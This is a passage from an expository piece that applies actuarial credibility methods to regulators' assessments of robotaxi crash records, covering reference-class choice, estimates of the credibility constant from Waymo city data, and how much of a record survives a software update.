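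The 5 percent margin and 90 percent probability have no deeper justification. If the insurer accepts a 10 percent margin, the standard falls to 271 incidents, and if it keeps the 5 percent margin but wants 99 percent probability, the standard rises to 2,654. Mahler and Dean's table of standards runs from 18 incidents to 151,367. They concede that the method involves "somewhat arbitrary judgments" but point out that insurers have found it useful for decades. An insurer with a poor standard will adjust its prices a little too quickly or too slowly, whereas a regulator with a poor standard will have to defend it at a hearing, where the company can propose a different number with equal justification.

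The standard also rises when incidents come in clusters. Mahler and Dean multiply it by the variance of the count divided by its mean. The hypothetical fleet with occasional mass failures has a yearly mean of 49 stranded vehicles and a variance of 919, so the regulator would need about 20,300 strandings. If the regulator counted events instead, for which the variance equals the mean, 1,082 events would be enough.

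A more serious weakness, as Venter observes, is that the limited-fluctuation weight ignores how accurate the other estimate is. If every fleet in a class ran the same software on the same streets, their true rates would be equal, and the class average would be the best estimate for each fleet, however unusual its own record. If the true rates in a class instead ranged from 0.1 to 20, the average would be a poor guide to any one fleet, and even a short record would deserve heavy weight. The square-root rule gives the same Z in both cases.

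### The weight with the smallest expected error

Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, included the class in the calculation. An insurer can price a machine shop using the rate for all machine shops or the shop's own accident record, and the two usually give different prices. Whitney reasoned that the right balance depends on how much exposure the shop has had, how reliable the class rate is, and how much the members of the class really differ. An unusual record is probably luck if all machine shops are about equally dangerous, but it probably reflects a real difference if they vary widely.

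The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave this idea its modern form in 1967, and extended it with Erwin Straub in 1970. Their formula follows from some school algebra and five quantities:

- θ is the system's true rate, which nobody knows.
- x is its observed rate over an exposure of w.
- μ is the average true rate in the reference class.
- V is the process variance, the chance variation in one system's record per unit of exposure, averaged over the class.
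- B is the between-system variance, which measures how much true rates differ within the class.

A variance is an average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is its square root.

The regulator estimates θ by Zx + (1 − Z)μ. The error in this estimate splits into two parts:

error = Z(x − θ) + (1 − Z)(μ − θ)

The first part comes from luck in the record, and the second comes from the real difference between the system and its class. To find the typical size of the error, square it and take the average over all the systems in the class and all the records that each might have had. The average of (x − θ)² is V/w, because more exposure reduces the chance variation in a rate. The average of (μ − θ)² is B. Squaring also produces a term in which the two parts multiply each other, but this averages zero, because luck is as likely to push a record up as down whatever the true rate.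 That leaves

average squared error = Z² × V/w + (1 − Z)² × B

Raising Z exposes the estimate to more luck, and lowering it ignores more of the real difference. The expression is a quadratic in Z, and it is smallest when Z = B / (B + V/w). Multiplying the top and bottom by w/B gives the Bühlmann–Straub formula:

Z = w / (w + K), where K = V / B

In *Topics in Credibility Theory*, Dean (2005) proves the slightly stronger result that the linear estimate with the smallest expected squared error has this form. A linear estimate multiplies the observed rate by one number and adds another.

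The credibility constant, K, is the exposure at which the system's own record gets half the weight. For Poisson incidents, the process variance equals the average rate, so V is 2 in the running example. Suppose the true rates in the class have a standard deviation of 1, so that B is also 1. K is then 2 million miles. After one million miles, the fleet with six incidents gets

Z = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3

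estimate = 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 2 = 3.33

Mahler and Dean illustrate the two variances with an example from the actuary Stephen Philbrick. Four marksmen each fire at their own target, at 10, 20, 30 and 40 along a line. An observer sees one shot land at 18 and, without knowing who fired it, has to predict where the same person's next shot will land. The scatter of each marksman's shots corresponds to V, and the spread of the targets corresponds to B. If the shots scatter with a standard deviation of 12, K is 144/125, or about 1.15 shots. A single shot then gets a weight of 46 percent, and the best prediction is 21.7. If the marksmen were twice as accurate, or the targets twice as far apart, K would fall to 0.29 and the weight would rise to 78 percent, because the observer could tell more easily who had fired.

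The two methods give very different weights to a thin record. For the class in the running example, they compare as follows.

| Million miles driven | Incidents expected at the class average | Weight under the square-root rule | Weight under Bühlmann–Straub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 14% | 83% |
| 100 | 200 | 43% | 98% |
| 541 | 1,082 | 100% | 99.6% |

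After 100 million miles, a regulator using the square-root rule would still judge a fleet mostly by its competitors' records. The rule gives the fleet's own record so little weight because it limits only the swings caused by chance. The Bühlmann–Straub formula also accounts for the error of relying on a class average that may not fit the fleet. The weight it gives the fleet's own record never quite reaches 1, but after a few tens of millions of miles the gap hardly matters.

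Clustered incidents lower the weight here too. If clustering tripled V and left B unchanged, K would be 6 million miles, and the fleet with six incidents would get a weight of only 1/7 and an estimate of 2.57.

### Fleets that grow, and rates that change

Bühlmann's original model assumes that every period of observation has the same exposure, so w is the number of periods. The Bühlmann–Straub model allows exposure to vary, which a growing robotaxi fleet needs. Suppose the fleet in the example had 3 incidents in its first 200,000 miles and 3 more in the next 800,000. Its rates in the two periods were 15 and 3.75 per million miles, and their simple average is 9.4. This model instead weights each period's rate by its miles, which gives 6 per million miles, the total incidents divided by the total miles.

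Both versions assume that the system's true rate stays constant. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), Bühlmann distinguished the assumption that all members of a class are alike from the assumption that each member stays the same from year to year. He observed that earlier actuaries had given up the first but kept the second. Dean warns that the second is "easily violated in practice", for example when a young driver gains experience. Software updates violate it more abruptly, so a regulator has to adjust the record for them before using the formula.

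Dean also cautions that one large customer is often less predictable than ten independent small ones with the same total exposure, so its record should get less weight than w/(w + K). The same is true of a large fleet whose cars can fail together, although counting each mass failure as one event removes much of the problem.

### From an estimate to a range of true rates

The regulator cannot tell from an estimate of 3.33 how likely it is that the fleet is really dangerous. To calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds 4, twice the class average, it has to assume something about how true rates are distributed across the class, beyond their mean and variance.

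Actuaries often assume a gamma distribution, a curve that covers only positive rates and has a longer tail on the high side. Its height at a rate of θ is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × e^(−bθ)

The number a controls the shape of the curve, and b controls its scale. The mean is a/b and the variance is a/b². With a = 4 and b = 2, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, as in the running example. About 4 percent of the fleets in such a class have a true rate above 4.

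Now the regulator observes k incidents in w million miles. According to Bayes' theorem, it should multiply the height of the curve at each rate by the probability that a system with that rate would have produced this record. The Poisson probability is proportional to θ^k × e^(−wθ), and the product is

θ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+w)θ)

This is another gamma curve, with a + k in place of a and b + w in place of b. It is the posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each true rate is once the regulator has taken the record into account. Its mean is

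(a + k) / (b + w)

In effect, the regulator treats the class as equivalent to 4 incidents in 2 million miles of earlier experience. It then adds the fleet's 6 incidents in 1 million miles, which gives 10 incidents in 3 million miles, or 3.33 per million miles.

This is the same answer as before. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* proves that the two methods always agree in the gamma–Poisson model, with K equal to b. The Bühlmann–Straub formula gives the best linear estimate for any distribution of true rates, as long as the variances are finite. If the true rates follow a gamma distribution and the incidents are Poisson, no other estimate, linear or not, has a smaller expected squared error.

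Venter traces the model to the actuary Ralph Keffer, who used it in 1929 to price group life insurance.

When a is a whole number, the regulator can use the ordinary Poisson formula to find the probability that the true rate exceeds a limit L. It equals the probability of at most a + k − 1 incidents when the expected number is L × (b + w). For the fleet with six incidents and a limit of 4, the expected number is 4 × 3 = 12. The probability of at most 9 incidents is then 24 percent, which is also the probability that the fleet's true rate exceeds the limit.

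| Fleet's record | Observed rate | Z | Estimated true rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No miles yet | none | 0% | 2.00 | 4% |
| 6 incidents in 1 million miles | 6 | 33% | 3.33 | 24% |
| 60 incidents in 10 million miles | 6 | 83% | 5.33 | 98% |
| 0 incidents in 100,000 miles | 0 | 5% | 1.90 | 3% |
| 0 incidents in 1 million miles | 0 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.2% |

The second and third fleets have the same observed rate, but the regulator should draw very different conclusions about them. The second fleet had six incidents in a million miles, so its true rate has a 95 percent chance of lying between 1.6 and 5.7 per million miles, and it could still be slightly safer than average. The third had sixty in ten million, which narrows the range to between 4.1 and 6.7, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation for its high rate.

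The 24 percent probability is about six times the starting probability, so the six incidents matter. It also depends heavily on K. If the class had the same average but its members differed more, so that K was 1 million miles, the probability would be 45 percent. If they differed less and K was 4 million miles, it would be 7 percent. Dean remarks that in practice a reasonable value of K usually serves insurers about as well as the most precise one. This is reassuring for a fleet with a long record, but when a company has driven only a million miles, K may matter as much as the incident count. The regulator has to estimate K from the records of the whole class.

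### What a clean record shows

A fleet with no incidents so far has an observed rate of zero, but it could still have an incident. With k = 0, the estimate in the running example is 4 / (2 + w). It starts at 2, falls to 1.33 after one million miles and to 1 after two million, and never reaches zero.

A clean million miles is good evidence against serious danger, lowering the probability that the true rate exceeds 4 from about 4 percent to 0.2 percent. It is weaker evidence that the fleet is better than its peers, since the probability that its true rate is above the class average of 2 falls from 43 percent to 15 percent. A clean 100,000 miles, California's minimum for a light-duty vehicle, lowers the estimated rate only from 2 to 1.90.

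Insurers treat drivers in the same way. In a worked example, Dean takes 1,000 car policies that averaged 0.228 claims each per year over three years. Each driver's own three-year record gets a weight of 21 percent, so the estimate for a driver with no claims falls only to 0.181 a year. A driver with five claims has an observed rate of 1.67 a year but an estimate of 0.527.

A regulator must assume something about a new robotaxi fleet, and the record of similar fleets is a better starting point than zero. After one million miles, two-thirds of the weight still comes from the rest of the class, so a company with a clean record might object that the regulator is holding other companies' crashes against it. That share gradually shrinks as the company drives more miles.

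### The case for and against shrinkage

Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. Its main advantage is that it makes estimates more accurate on average across many systems. In the running example, after each fleet has driven one million miles, the observed rates have an average squared error of 2. The regulator would do better by ignoring the records and using the class average for every fleet, which gives an error of 1. The weighted estimate has an error of 0.67. After ten million miles, the observed rates have an error of only 0.20, and weighting reduces it slightly, to 0.17.

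Venter gives an example from baseball. A player's batting average early in the season is a poor forecast of the average for the whole season, and giving some weight to other players' early averages improves the forecast considerably. A player with an extraordinary first month has usually been lucky as well as good. Likewise, the worst record in a class of robotaxi fleets is probably due partly to bad luck and partly to how dangerous the fleet is.

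The shrinkage that provides this accuracy also makes an exceptionally dangerous new system look closer to average than it is. If a fleet's true rate is 6 incidents per million miles, its estimate after one million miles will average only 3.33. The estimate will not reach 4, on average, until the fleet has driven two million miles and had 12 incidents, 8 more than an average fleet would have had. After one million miles, weighting makes the estimate for this fleet less accurate, with an expected squared error of 7.8 compared with 6 for the observed rate.

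Few fleets are in this position. After one million miles, weighting reduces the expected error for every fleet with a true rate between about 0.8 and 5.2. These fleets make up 92 percent of the class. Another 7 percent are safer than that, and the weighted estimate tends to overstate their rates. Only 0.7 percent are more dangerous, but they are the fleets the regulator most needs to find.

An insurer can accept such errors more easily than a regulator can. If it charges some customers too little and others too much, the mistakes largely cancel, and Dean describes an adjustment that makes the premiums add up to the right total. If a regulator underestimates one fleet's risk, overestimating another's does not offset the injuries the first fleet causes. The formula also treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, which suits pricing better than public safety.

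The regulator should act on the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds the limit, not on the estimate alone. The fleet with six incidents in a million miles has an estimate of 3.33 per million miles, below the limit of 4, and a regulator looking only at that number might do nothing. Yet there is a 24 percent chance that its true rate is above the limit, which may well justify some action, depending on the harm at stake. A fleet with 36 incidents in ten million miles has the same estimate, but the probability is only about 11 percent, because its longer record leaves less room for a high true rate. The regulator therefore has more reason to worry about the first fleet.

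This reply is correct but incomplete, because shrinkage affects the probability as well as the estimate, and the probability depends on the assumed distribution of true rates across the class. If 16 fleets in every 17 have a true rate of 1.75 incidents per million miles and the seventeenth has a rate of 6, the average is still 2, the between-system variance is still 1, and K is still 2 million miles. The Bühlmann–Straub estimate for a fleet with six incidents in its first million miles is therefore still 3.33, but the probability that its true rate exceeds 4 is 59 percent, compared with 24 percent under a gamma curve with the same mean and variance. A class of mostly sound systems with an occasional very bad one is a realistic possibility for new technology, and for such a class the gamma curve would understate the danger from a bad early record. A regulator should therefore repeat the calculation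 with at least one such alternative before it treats a figure like 24 percent as reassuring.

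## Choosing the reference class and estimating how much its members differ

The running example assumed that similar fleets average 2 incidents per million miles and that K is 2 million miles. Both numbers describe the reference class, so a regulator that chose a different class would get different numbers and could reach a different decision about the same six incidents.

### Which systems count as similar

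Other companies' fleets are the most natural reference class for a robotaxi company. Their vehicles do the same job, and the spread of their crash rates shows how much more dangerous one company's system can be than another's. But outsiders can't calculate most of those rates because the federal crash file doesn't include mileage. California's DMV collects mileage and could build such a class, though it would have few members if it excluded fleets that still use test drivers.

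The same company's fleets in other cities run nearly the same software, so they share its faults, but they drive on different streets. If a regulator uses only these fleets as the reference class, a company that is dangerous everywhere will look normal. Using earlier versions of the system has the same problem, and an update may have changed the crash rate.

Human drivers supply far more data than any group of robotaxis. Researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human miles in the same four markets. Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall but a higher rate than humans in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The researchers used human drivers as a benchmark, which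 is sound. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided the benchmark into eleven crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, since a fleet can be safer than humans overall and still be worse at, for example, left turns.

Human drivers make a poor reference class. If the class average is the human rate, a fleet that has driven no miles gets an estimate equal to the human rate. The regulator would then be assuming an answer to the question it has to investigate.

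Using the human average instead of the robotaxi average can make a new fleet's estimate too high or too low. Suppose K is 2 million miles and the limit is 4 incidents per million miles. If humans average 6 and existing robotaxi fleets average 2, a new fleet with one incident in its first million miles gets an estimate of 4.33 when the regulator uses the human average. That is over the limit, even though the fleet's record is better than a typical robotaxi fleet's. If humans average 2 and robotaxi fleets average 5, a new fleet with six incidents in its first million miles gets 3.33 and passes, but the robotaxi average would give it 5.33.

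A regulator can't estimate K from the spread of human crash rates either. Those rates vary because some people drink, tire easily or look at their phones, and that variation isn't evidence of how much one company's software differs from another's.

Human crash data can still help make robotaxi records from different cities comparable. Joseph Boor, in *The Complement of Credibility* (1996), describes Harwayne's method, in which an insurer scales losses from each of the other states to the general level of the state it is pricing. Similarly, if human drivers crash 1.5 times as often per mile in one city as in another, a regulator could multiply a company's crash rate in the safer city by 1.5 before using it as a comparison for the riskier one. This assumes that the difference between the cities affects software as much as it affects people. That seems reasonable for crashes that other drivers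 cause, but less so near roadworks and emergency vehicles, where, as Jang notes, automated systems may fail differently from people.

### The reference-class problem

Philosophers of probability have worried about how to choose a reference class since John Venn in the 1860s. Any case belongs to many groups, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. The reference-class problem is that the data may not show which frequency to use as the probability for that case.

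The philosopher Renée Bolinger adapts an example from L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the thousand are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian Boy Scout in the crowd. The probability that he sneaked in is 99 percent if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10 percent as a Scout and 33 percent as a Canadian. The group that fits him best, Canadian Scouts, has no other members.

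A robotaxi fleet under review is in Alfred's position. The class that fits it best is the fleet itself, but its record is too thin to rely on alone. Suppose the company's fleets elsewhere average 5 incidents per million miles, and other companies' fleets in the same city average 2. If K is 2 million miles for both classes, a fleet with 6 incidents in a million miles has an estimated rate of 5.33 using the first class and 3.33 using the second. The choice of class therefore determines whether the fleet exceeds a limit of 4.

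This is less of a problem for insurers because they make so many predictions. If two ways of classifying a million drivers give different prices for 50,000 of them, the insurer can wait a year, see how many claims those 50,000 make, and drop the classification that predicted them badly. A regulator with five fleets has too few to test classifications this way.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested in 2009 that lawyers could choose between reference classes the way statisticians choose between models. According to a University of Kent blog post, his main technique is Akaike's information criterion, which scores a model on how well it fits the data and subtracts a penalty for each extra quantity it has to estimate. The post describes the appeal as consistency, since everyone would choose by the same rule. But with data from only a handful of fleets, the criterion will often be unable to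 distinguish between the candidate classes.

Hierarchical pooling avoids some of the choice between reference classes by using several nested classes at once. The regulator first estimates the company's typical rate by taking a weighted average of its record elsewhere and the average for all companies. It then combines that estimate with the city's record in the same way. If the company's fleets elsewhere average 5, all companies average 2, and each figure gets half the weight, the company's typical rate is 3.5. The estimate for the fleet with six incidents is then 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3.5 = 4.33. The method needs a credibility constant at each level, so people may still disagree about how much cities differ and how much companies differ, but data can help settle those questions.

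### What makes a choice defensible

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013), which governs how American actuaries use credibility methods, requires comparison data to have characteristics similar to those of the risk under study. Actuaries should not use data that don't meet this requirement and can't be adjusted to meet it.

For a suspension decision, the members of a reference class should have incidents with similar causes. Driverless taxis on city streets at similar speeds can form one class, but a self-driving lorry on a motorway belongs in another because it crashes for different reasons. One practical test is for the regulator to ask, before looking at any crash records, whether it would expect one member to be more dangerous than another. If so, perhaps because one fleet works only at night, the regulator should adjust for the difference or leave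 that fleet out.

Requiring members to be more similar makes the class smaller, and under the standard, actuaries should balance similarity against size. Boor illustrates the trade-off with a class of insurance customers whose losses were $50 per unit of exposure in the past year. The average was $55 for the class's immediate group and $68 for the whole book of business. The $68 figure is more stable because it is based on more customers, but Boor judges it about $15 too high for this class and prefers the $55.

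To estimate K, a regulator also needs enough members in the reference class, and more miles from each member can't make up for having too few. With a hundred million miles from two fleets, a regulator would know precisely how safe those two are, but very little about how much fleets in general differ.

The fleet under review must not supply most of the data in its own reference class. If it drove 90 percent of the class's miles, its own record would make up 93 percent of the estimate even with a credibility weight (Z) of one-third, because it also makes up most of the class average. Boor's formula for the error of a blended estimate shows how such overlap reduces the benefit of blending. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, the best blend halves the expected squared error, but when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it removes only a quarter. Regulators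 can avoid the problem by leaving the fleet under review out of the class average.

Finally, the regulator should fix the class before the incidents happen, preferably when it grants the permit. After six crashes, the company will want to be compared with the safest fleets in the country, and an official who already wants to suspend it will be tempted to compare it with more dangerous ones. The regulator should also specify when a company leaves the class. If regulators dropped every company that failed, such as Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis, robotaxi fleets would look safer and more alike than they really are.

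### Jang's model of Waymo's cities

Jang applied hierarchical pooling to the 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, mainly to help insurers set prices in cities where Waymo had not yet driven much. Jang's reference class is therefore one company's fleets in different cities.

In the model, crashes follow a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm of the crash rate is a sum:

log(rate) = baseline + road, weather and night-driving features + city effect + version effect + city–version effect

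Each of the last three terms comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the model estimates the width of each curve. If the cities' rates are close together, the curve for the city effect is narrow and the model pulls every city's estimated rate strongly towards the average. Jang shows that a simplified version of the model gives a weight of the Bühlmann–Straub form, with the number of crashes as the exposure and 1/τ² as K, where τ is the standard deviation of the city effects.

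The model's new feature is that its estimate for a city gives more weight to data from similar cities. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 metres across, and described every hexagon by its roads, land use, population, walking and cycling, and history of fatal crashes. A small neural network learned to place hexagons close together if human drivers crash at similar rates in them. A city's position is the average of its hexagons' positions, and the distance between two cities' positions determines their similarity, which can be at most 1. San Francisco and Boston have a similarity of 0.87. Austin and Phoenix have a similarity of 0.91, so the model's estimate for each relies heavily on data from the other.

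But Austin has the highest crash rate of the four cities in Jang's table, at 10.2 per million miles, and Phoenix has the lowest, at 2.9. Either the similarity measure misses something important about robotaxi crashes or at least one of the rates is wrong.

Jang tested the model by leaving out one city at a time, fitting the model to the other three, and calculating the probability of the omitted city's crash count under the fitted model. Each score is the sum of the logarithms of these four probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

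| How the cities share information | Total score |
|---|---|
| One crash rate for all cities | −133.2 |
| Cities differ, none more alike than others | −28.2 |
| Similarity from human crash rates alone | −29.6 |
| Similarity learned by the neural network | −30.2 |
| Similarity from a simple comparison of features | −30.2 |

The single-pool model did far worse than every model that let cities differ, and most of its loss came from Phoenix. Jang summarises this as partial pooling beating "no pooling", but the losing model pooled everything. The test couldn't include a model that relied on each city's own record, because the hidden city had no record to use. The test therefore establishes that a regulator shouldn't assume one crash rate for every city, but not how far to pull a city with a substantial record towards the average.

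No similarity measure beat the model that ignored similarity, but that model's lead was narrow, and the order changed when Jang reran the calculation with different random numbers. To find out whether more data would help, Jang simulated cities whose crash rates followed the learned similarities. With four cities and 648 crashes, the learned measure still showed no advantage in about a quarter of the simulations, and more crashes would not have fixed this. With 40 crashes per city, it took about twelve cities for the learned measure to beat the simple one 80 percent of the time.

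Waymo has since passed that number, and was serving 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). But at 5.6 crashes per million miles, it takes about 7 million miles to record 40 crashes, and a city where service began that month will need time to reach that mileage. Twelve is also optimistic, because the learned similarities in the simulations were correct by construction.

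### Estimating K from the four cities

To estimate K, an analyst has to separate the variation within each member's record from the variation between members. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the usual formulas. For the process variance, the analyst splits each record into periods and measures how far the rate in each period strays from that member's own average:

V = Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − xᵢ)² / Σ(nᵢ − 1)

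Here xᵢⱼ is the rate of member i in period j, wᵢⱼ is the exposure in that period, xᵢ is the member's overall rate and nᵢ is its number of periods. For the between-system variance, the analyst measures how far the members' overall rates stray from the class average, μ, and subtracts what chance would have produced anyway:

B = [Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² − (r − 1)V] / (w − Σ wᵢ²/w)

where r is the number of members, wᵢ is each member's exposure and w is the total. An analyst who lacks usable data by period can assume that incidents are Poisson and set V equal to μ.

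Jang reports the weights Z but not K. Rearranging Z = w/(w + K) gives K = w(1 − Z)/Z. For Austin this is 7.29 × 0.885/0.115, or 56 million miles, and the result is the same for the other three cities. A fleet would have to drive that far, and have over 300 crashes at the average rate, before its own record received half the weight in the estimate.

Under the Poisson assumption, the same city totals give a completely different K.

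| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Miles × squared gap from average | Weight printed by Jang | Weight under Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 7.0 | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 2.9 | 342.9 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 7.2 | 69.6 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 10.2 | 151.9 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Total | 116.0 | 5.59 | 635.4 | | |

The last part of the formula, w − Σ wᵢ²/w, comes to 79.7. Therefore

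B = (635.4 − 3 × 5.59) / 79.7 = 7.76

K = 5.59 / 7.76 = 0.72 million miles

The two values of K differ by a factor of nearly 80. Austin's observed rate is 10.2 reportable crashes per million miles. Jang's weight gives an estimate of 6.1, while the Poisson weight gives 9.7. If the limit were 8, Austin's fleet would pass under Jang's weight and fail under the Poisson weight.

The gap comes from the process variance, V. If Jang used the standard formula for B, a K of 56 million miles implies a V of about 144, which is 26 times the Poisson value, and a B of about 2.6. With that much chance variation, four cities with identical true rates would show differences as large as those observed roughly one time in five.

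### Real variation or missing mileage

Crash counts could vary more than the Poisson formula allows. Crashes that come in batches could produce 26 times the Poisson value, but only if each event involved about 26 cars. Crash rates might also change with the seasons or as the fleet grows. To produce a V of 144 in quarterly data, a typical city's rate would need a standard deviation of about 70 percent of its average, whereas chance alone gives a quarter with 30 crashes a standard deviation of 18 percent. Anyone watching the fleet would notice swings of 70 percent.

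A more likely explanation is that nobody outside Waymo knows how many miles each software version drove. Jang estimated V from cells that divide each city's record by version and quarter. One of the three version labels covered about 99 percent of the crashes, but the paper does not report how the miles were divided among them. Suppose, for illustration, that each version was assigned a third of the miles in every quarter. The main version would then appear to crash three times as often as it really did, and the other two would appear almost never to crash. Applying the formula for V to 60 such cells (four cities, three versions and five quarters) gives roughly 150, close to the 144 behind the printed weights. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that an assumption about how the miles were divided could account for all the extra variation.

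Other results in the paper suggest the same thing. The fitted version effects imply that the main version crashes about 14 to 16 times as often per mile as the other two. So large a difference between versions of one company's software is hard to believe, but the model would produce it if the rare versions had been credited with miles they never drove.

The forecasts for new cities look distorted too. The model predicts 0.98 crashes per million miles for Denver, with a 95 percent interval of 0.2 to 3.9, although Waymo averaged 5.59 in the four cities in the model's data. The forecast seems to describe an average of the three versions rather than the one that does nearly all the driving. If a regulator took 0.98 as the class average, a Denver fleet that matched Waymo's average elsewhere would look almost six times as dangerous as expected.

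The hierarchical model also contradicts the printed weights. It puts the standard deviation of the city effects at 0.38, though with wide uncertainty. In Jang's simplified formula, that value gives Austin, with 74 crashes, a weight of 0.91 and the other cities weights between 0.95 and 0.97. These are very near the Poisson weights, so the low weights in the abstract, 0.12 to 0.46, probably result from the missing mileage. An insurer or regulator should not treat 56 million miles as a known property of robotaxis.

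The Poisson figure of 0.72 million is also fragile because it depends on Jang's assumption that each city's share of Waymo's miles stayed constant. EVMagz lists Waymo's miles in each city up to June 2025. Subtracting these from the December 2025 totals gives each city's miles for the second half of 2025, which is more than half of the period the crash file covers.

| City | Share of miles Jang used | Share in July–December 2025 | Crash rate with Jang's share | Crash rate with the later share |
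|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 31.4% | 31.7% | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Phoenix | 40.2% | 29.7% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 22.2% | 28.6% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Austin | 6.3% | 10.1% | 10.2 | 6.3 |

Most of Austin's apparent danger disappears, and San Francisco now has the highest rate. The total of 116 million miles may also be too low. Waymo reports 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026, which leaves about 125 million for the nine months after June 2025, although some of those miles were driven outside the four cities.

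Because the cities now look more alike, B falls from 7.76 to 1.84 and K rises to 3.0 million miles, four times the earlier figure, although the crash count hasn't changed. The weights become 0.79 for Austin and 0.92 for the others. If the process variance really were 144, the formula for B would give a negative number. The textbook chapter warns that this can happen when variation within members is large enough to hide the differences between them. The method then can't measure those differences, and the analyst has to find K in some other way.

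The revised calculation puts Austin's rate at 6.2, almost the same as Jang's 6.1, because Jang's very low weight for Austin happened to cancel most of an error in Austin's mileage.

### Setting K when there are few members

Four members are too few to estimate K precisely, even with better mileage data. If a regulator knew each member's true rate exactly, and such rates follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the between-system variance would still run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. With twelve members, it would run from half to nearly three times the estimate.

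All of these figures for K also describe how one company's crash rate varies between cities. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a company needs to know how much companies differ, and public data on that are even scarcer. For the next few years, regulators will therefore have to choose K largely by judgement. This is accepted practice in insurance. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* notes that actuaries sometimes choose K by judgement, with a smaller value if they want estimates to respond quickly to a member's record and a larger one if they want stability.

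Officials will find it hard to say whether K should be 1 million miles or 4 million, but they can more easily discuss how widely they expect fleets to differ, which determines K. The table below converts this spread into K for a class that averages 2 incidents per million miles, using the gamma curve from the running example. It also gives the probability that each of two fleets with bad records has a true rate above 4 per million miles.

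| K (million miles) | Range covering 95% of fleets' true rates | 25 incidents in 5 million miles | 60 incidents in 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 5.6 | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 4.4 | 55% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.9 to 3.6 | 29% | 93% |

An official should choose a K near 4 million miles if they think the worst fleets are about four times as dangerous as the best, and about 1 million miles if they think the worst could be 20 times as dangerous.

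The choice hardly matters for the fleet with 60 incidents, but it could decide the outcome for the fleet with 25, even though that fleet has driven five million miles and has an observed rate above the limit. A regulator that published only the middle figure, 55 percent, would hide how much it depends on an assumption.

The regulator should therefore publish its K, along with the range it considers plausible and its reasons for both, before it has a case to decide. The Actuarial Standards Board likewise expects actuaries to disclose their credibility procedures, and any material changes to them, where appropriate. In each case, the regulator should run the calculation at both ends of the range. If the two results support different decisions, as they might for the fleet with 25 incidents, the regulator should state this in the order and look for evidence that does not depend on K, such as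 the causes of the individual crashes.

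## Deciding how much of the record survives a software update

The calculations so far assume that the same unchanging system produced a fleet's whole record. But a robotaxi company can replace the software in every car overnight, and Jang describes each release as a discontinuous change in the insured risk. An update may repair the fault behind a run of crashes or introduce a new one. In its crash-reporting order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the federal road-safety agency NHTSA listed software updates among the possible sources of safety problems.

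Suppose the fleet with 6 incidents in its first million miles installs an update and then drives 200,000 miles without an incident. The regulator could keep the whole record, start afresh, or count only a fraction of the old incidents and the same fraction of the old miles. The reference class still counts as 4 incidents in 2 million miles, so the estimates per million miles are

full record: (4 + 6 + 0) / (2 + 1 + 0.2) = 3.13

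discount of one half: (4 + 3 + 0) / (2 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 2.59

full reset: (4 + 0) / (2 + 0.2) = 1.82

The probability that the true rate exceeds 4 is 18 percent with the full record, 9 percent with the discount and 2 percent after the reset. The new driving explains little of this difference. If the update had left the true rate at 6, the fleet would still have a 30 percent chance of completing 200,000 miles without an incident.

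### Why neither extreme works

If every release wipes the record, a company can keep a dangerous fleet from scrutiny by updating it often. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of 6 incidents per million miles and the company releases a new version every 200,000 miles. The fleet's estimated rate passes 4 only if a version has at least five incidents, which happens in fewer than 1 percent of releases. After 50 releases, the fleet will have had about 60 incidents in ten million miles. The full record would give a 98 percent probability that the rate exceeds 4, but the regulator would be starting again from the class average. If a new version number were enough to trigger the reset, the company could do this without changing the software.

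Keeping the whole record after an update gives a company almost no credit for real repairs. If the company with 60 incidents finds the fault and brings its true rate down to 1, its estimate will take another 40 million miles to fall to the class average of 2. That weakens the incentive to make the repair, even though California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that they will provide updates when safety calls for them.

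A long good record creates the opposite problem: it can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has 100 incidents in 100 million miles, installs an update, and then has 6 more in the next million. The full-record estimate is 1.07, which looks excellent, but at the old rate the chance of six or more incidents in a million miles is below one in a thousand. A regulator should therefore also look at the new version's record on its own, whatever discount it uses.

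### Two ways to discount

The calculation with a discount of one half uses what statisticians call a power prior. They raise the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) describes this as a compromise between trusting the data completely and ignoring them. For Poisson incidents, a power of one half halves both the incident count and the miles.

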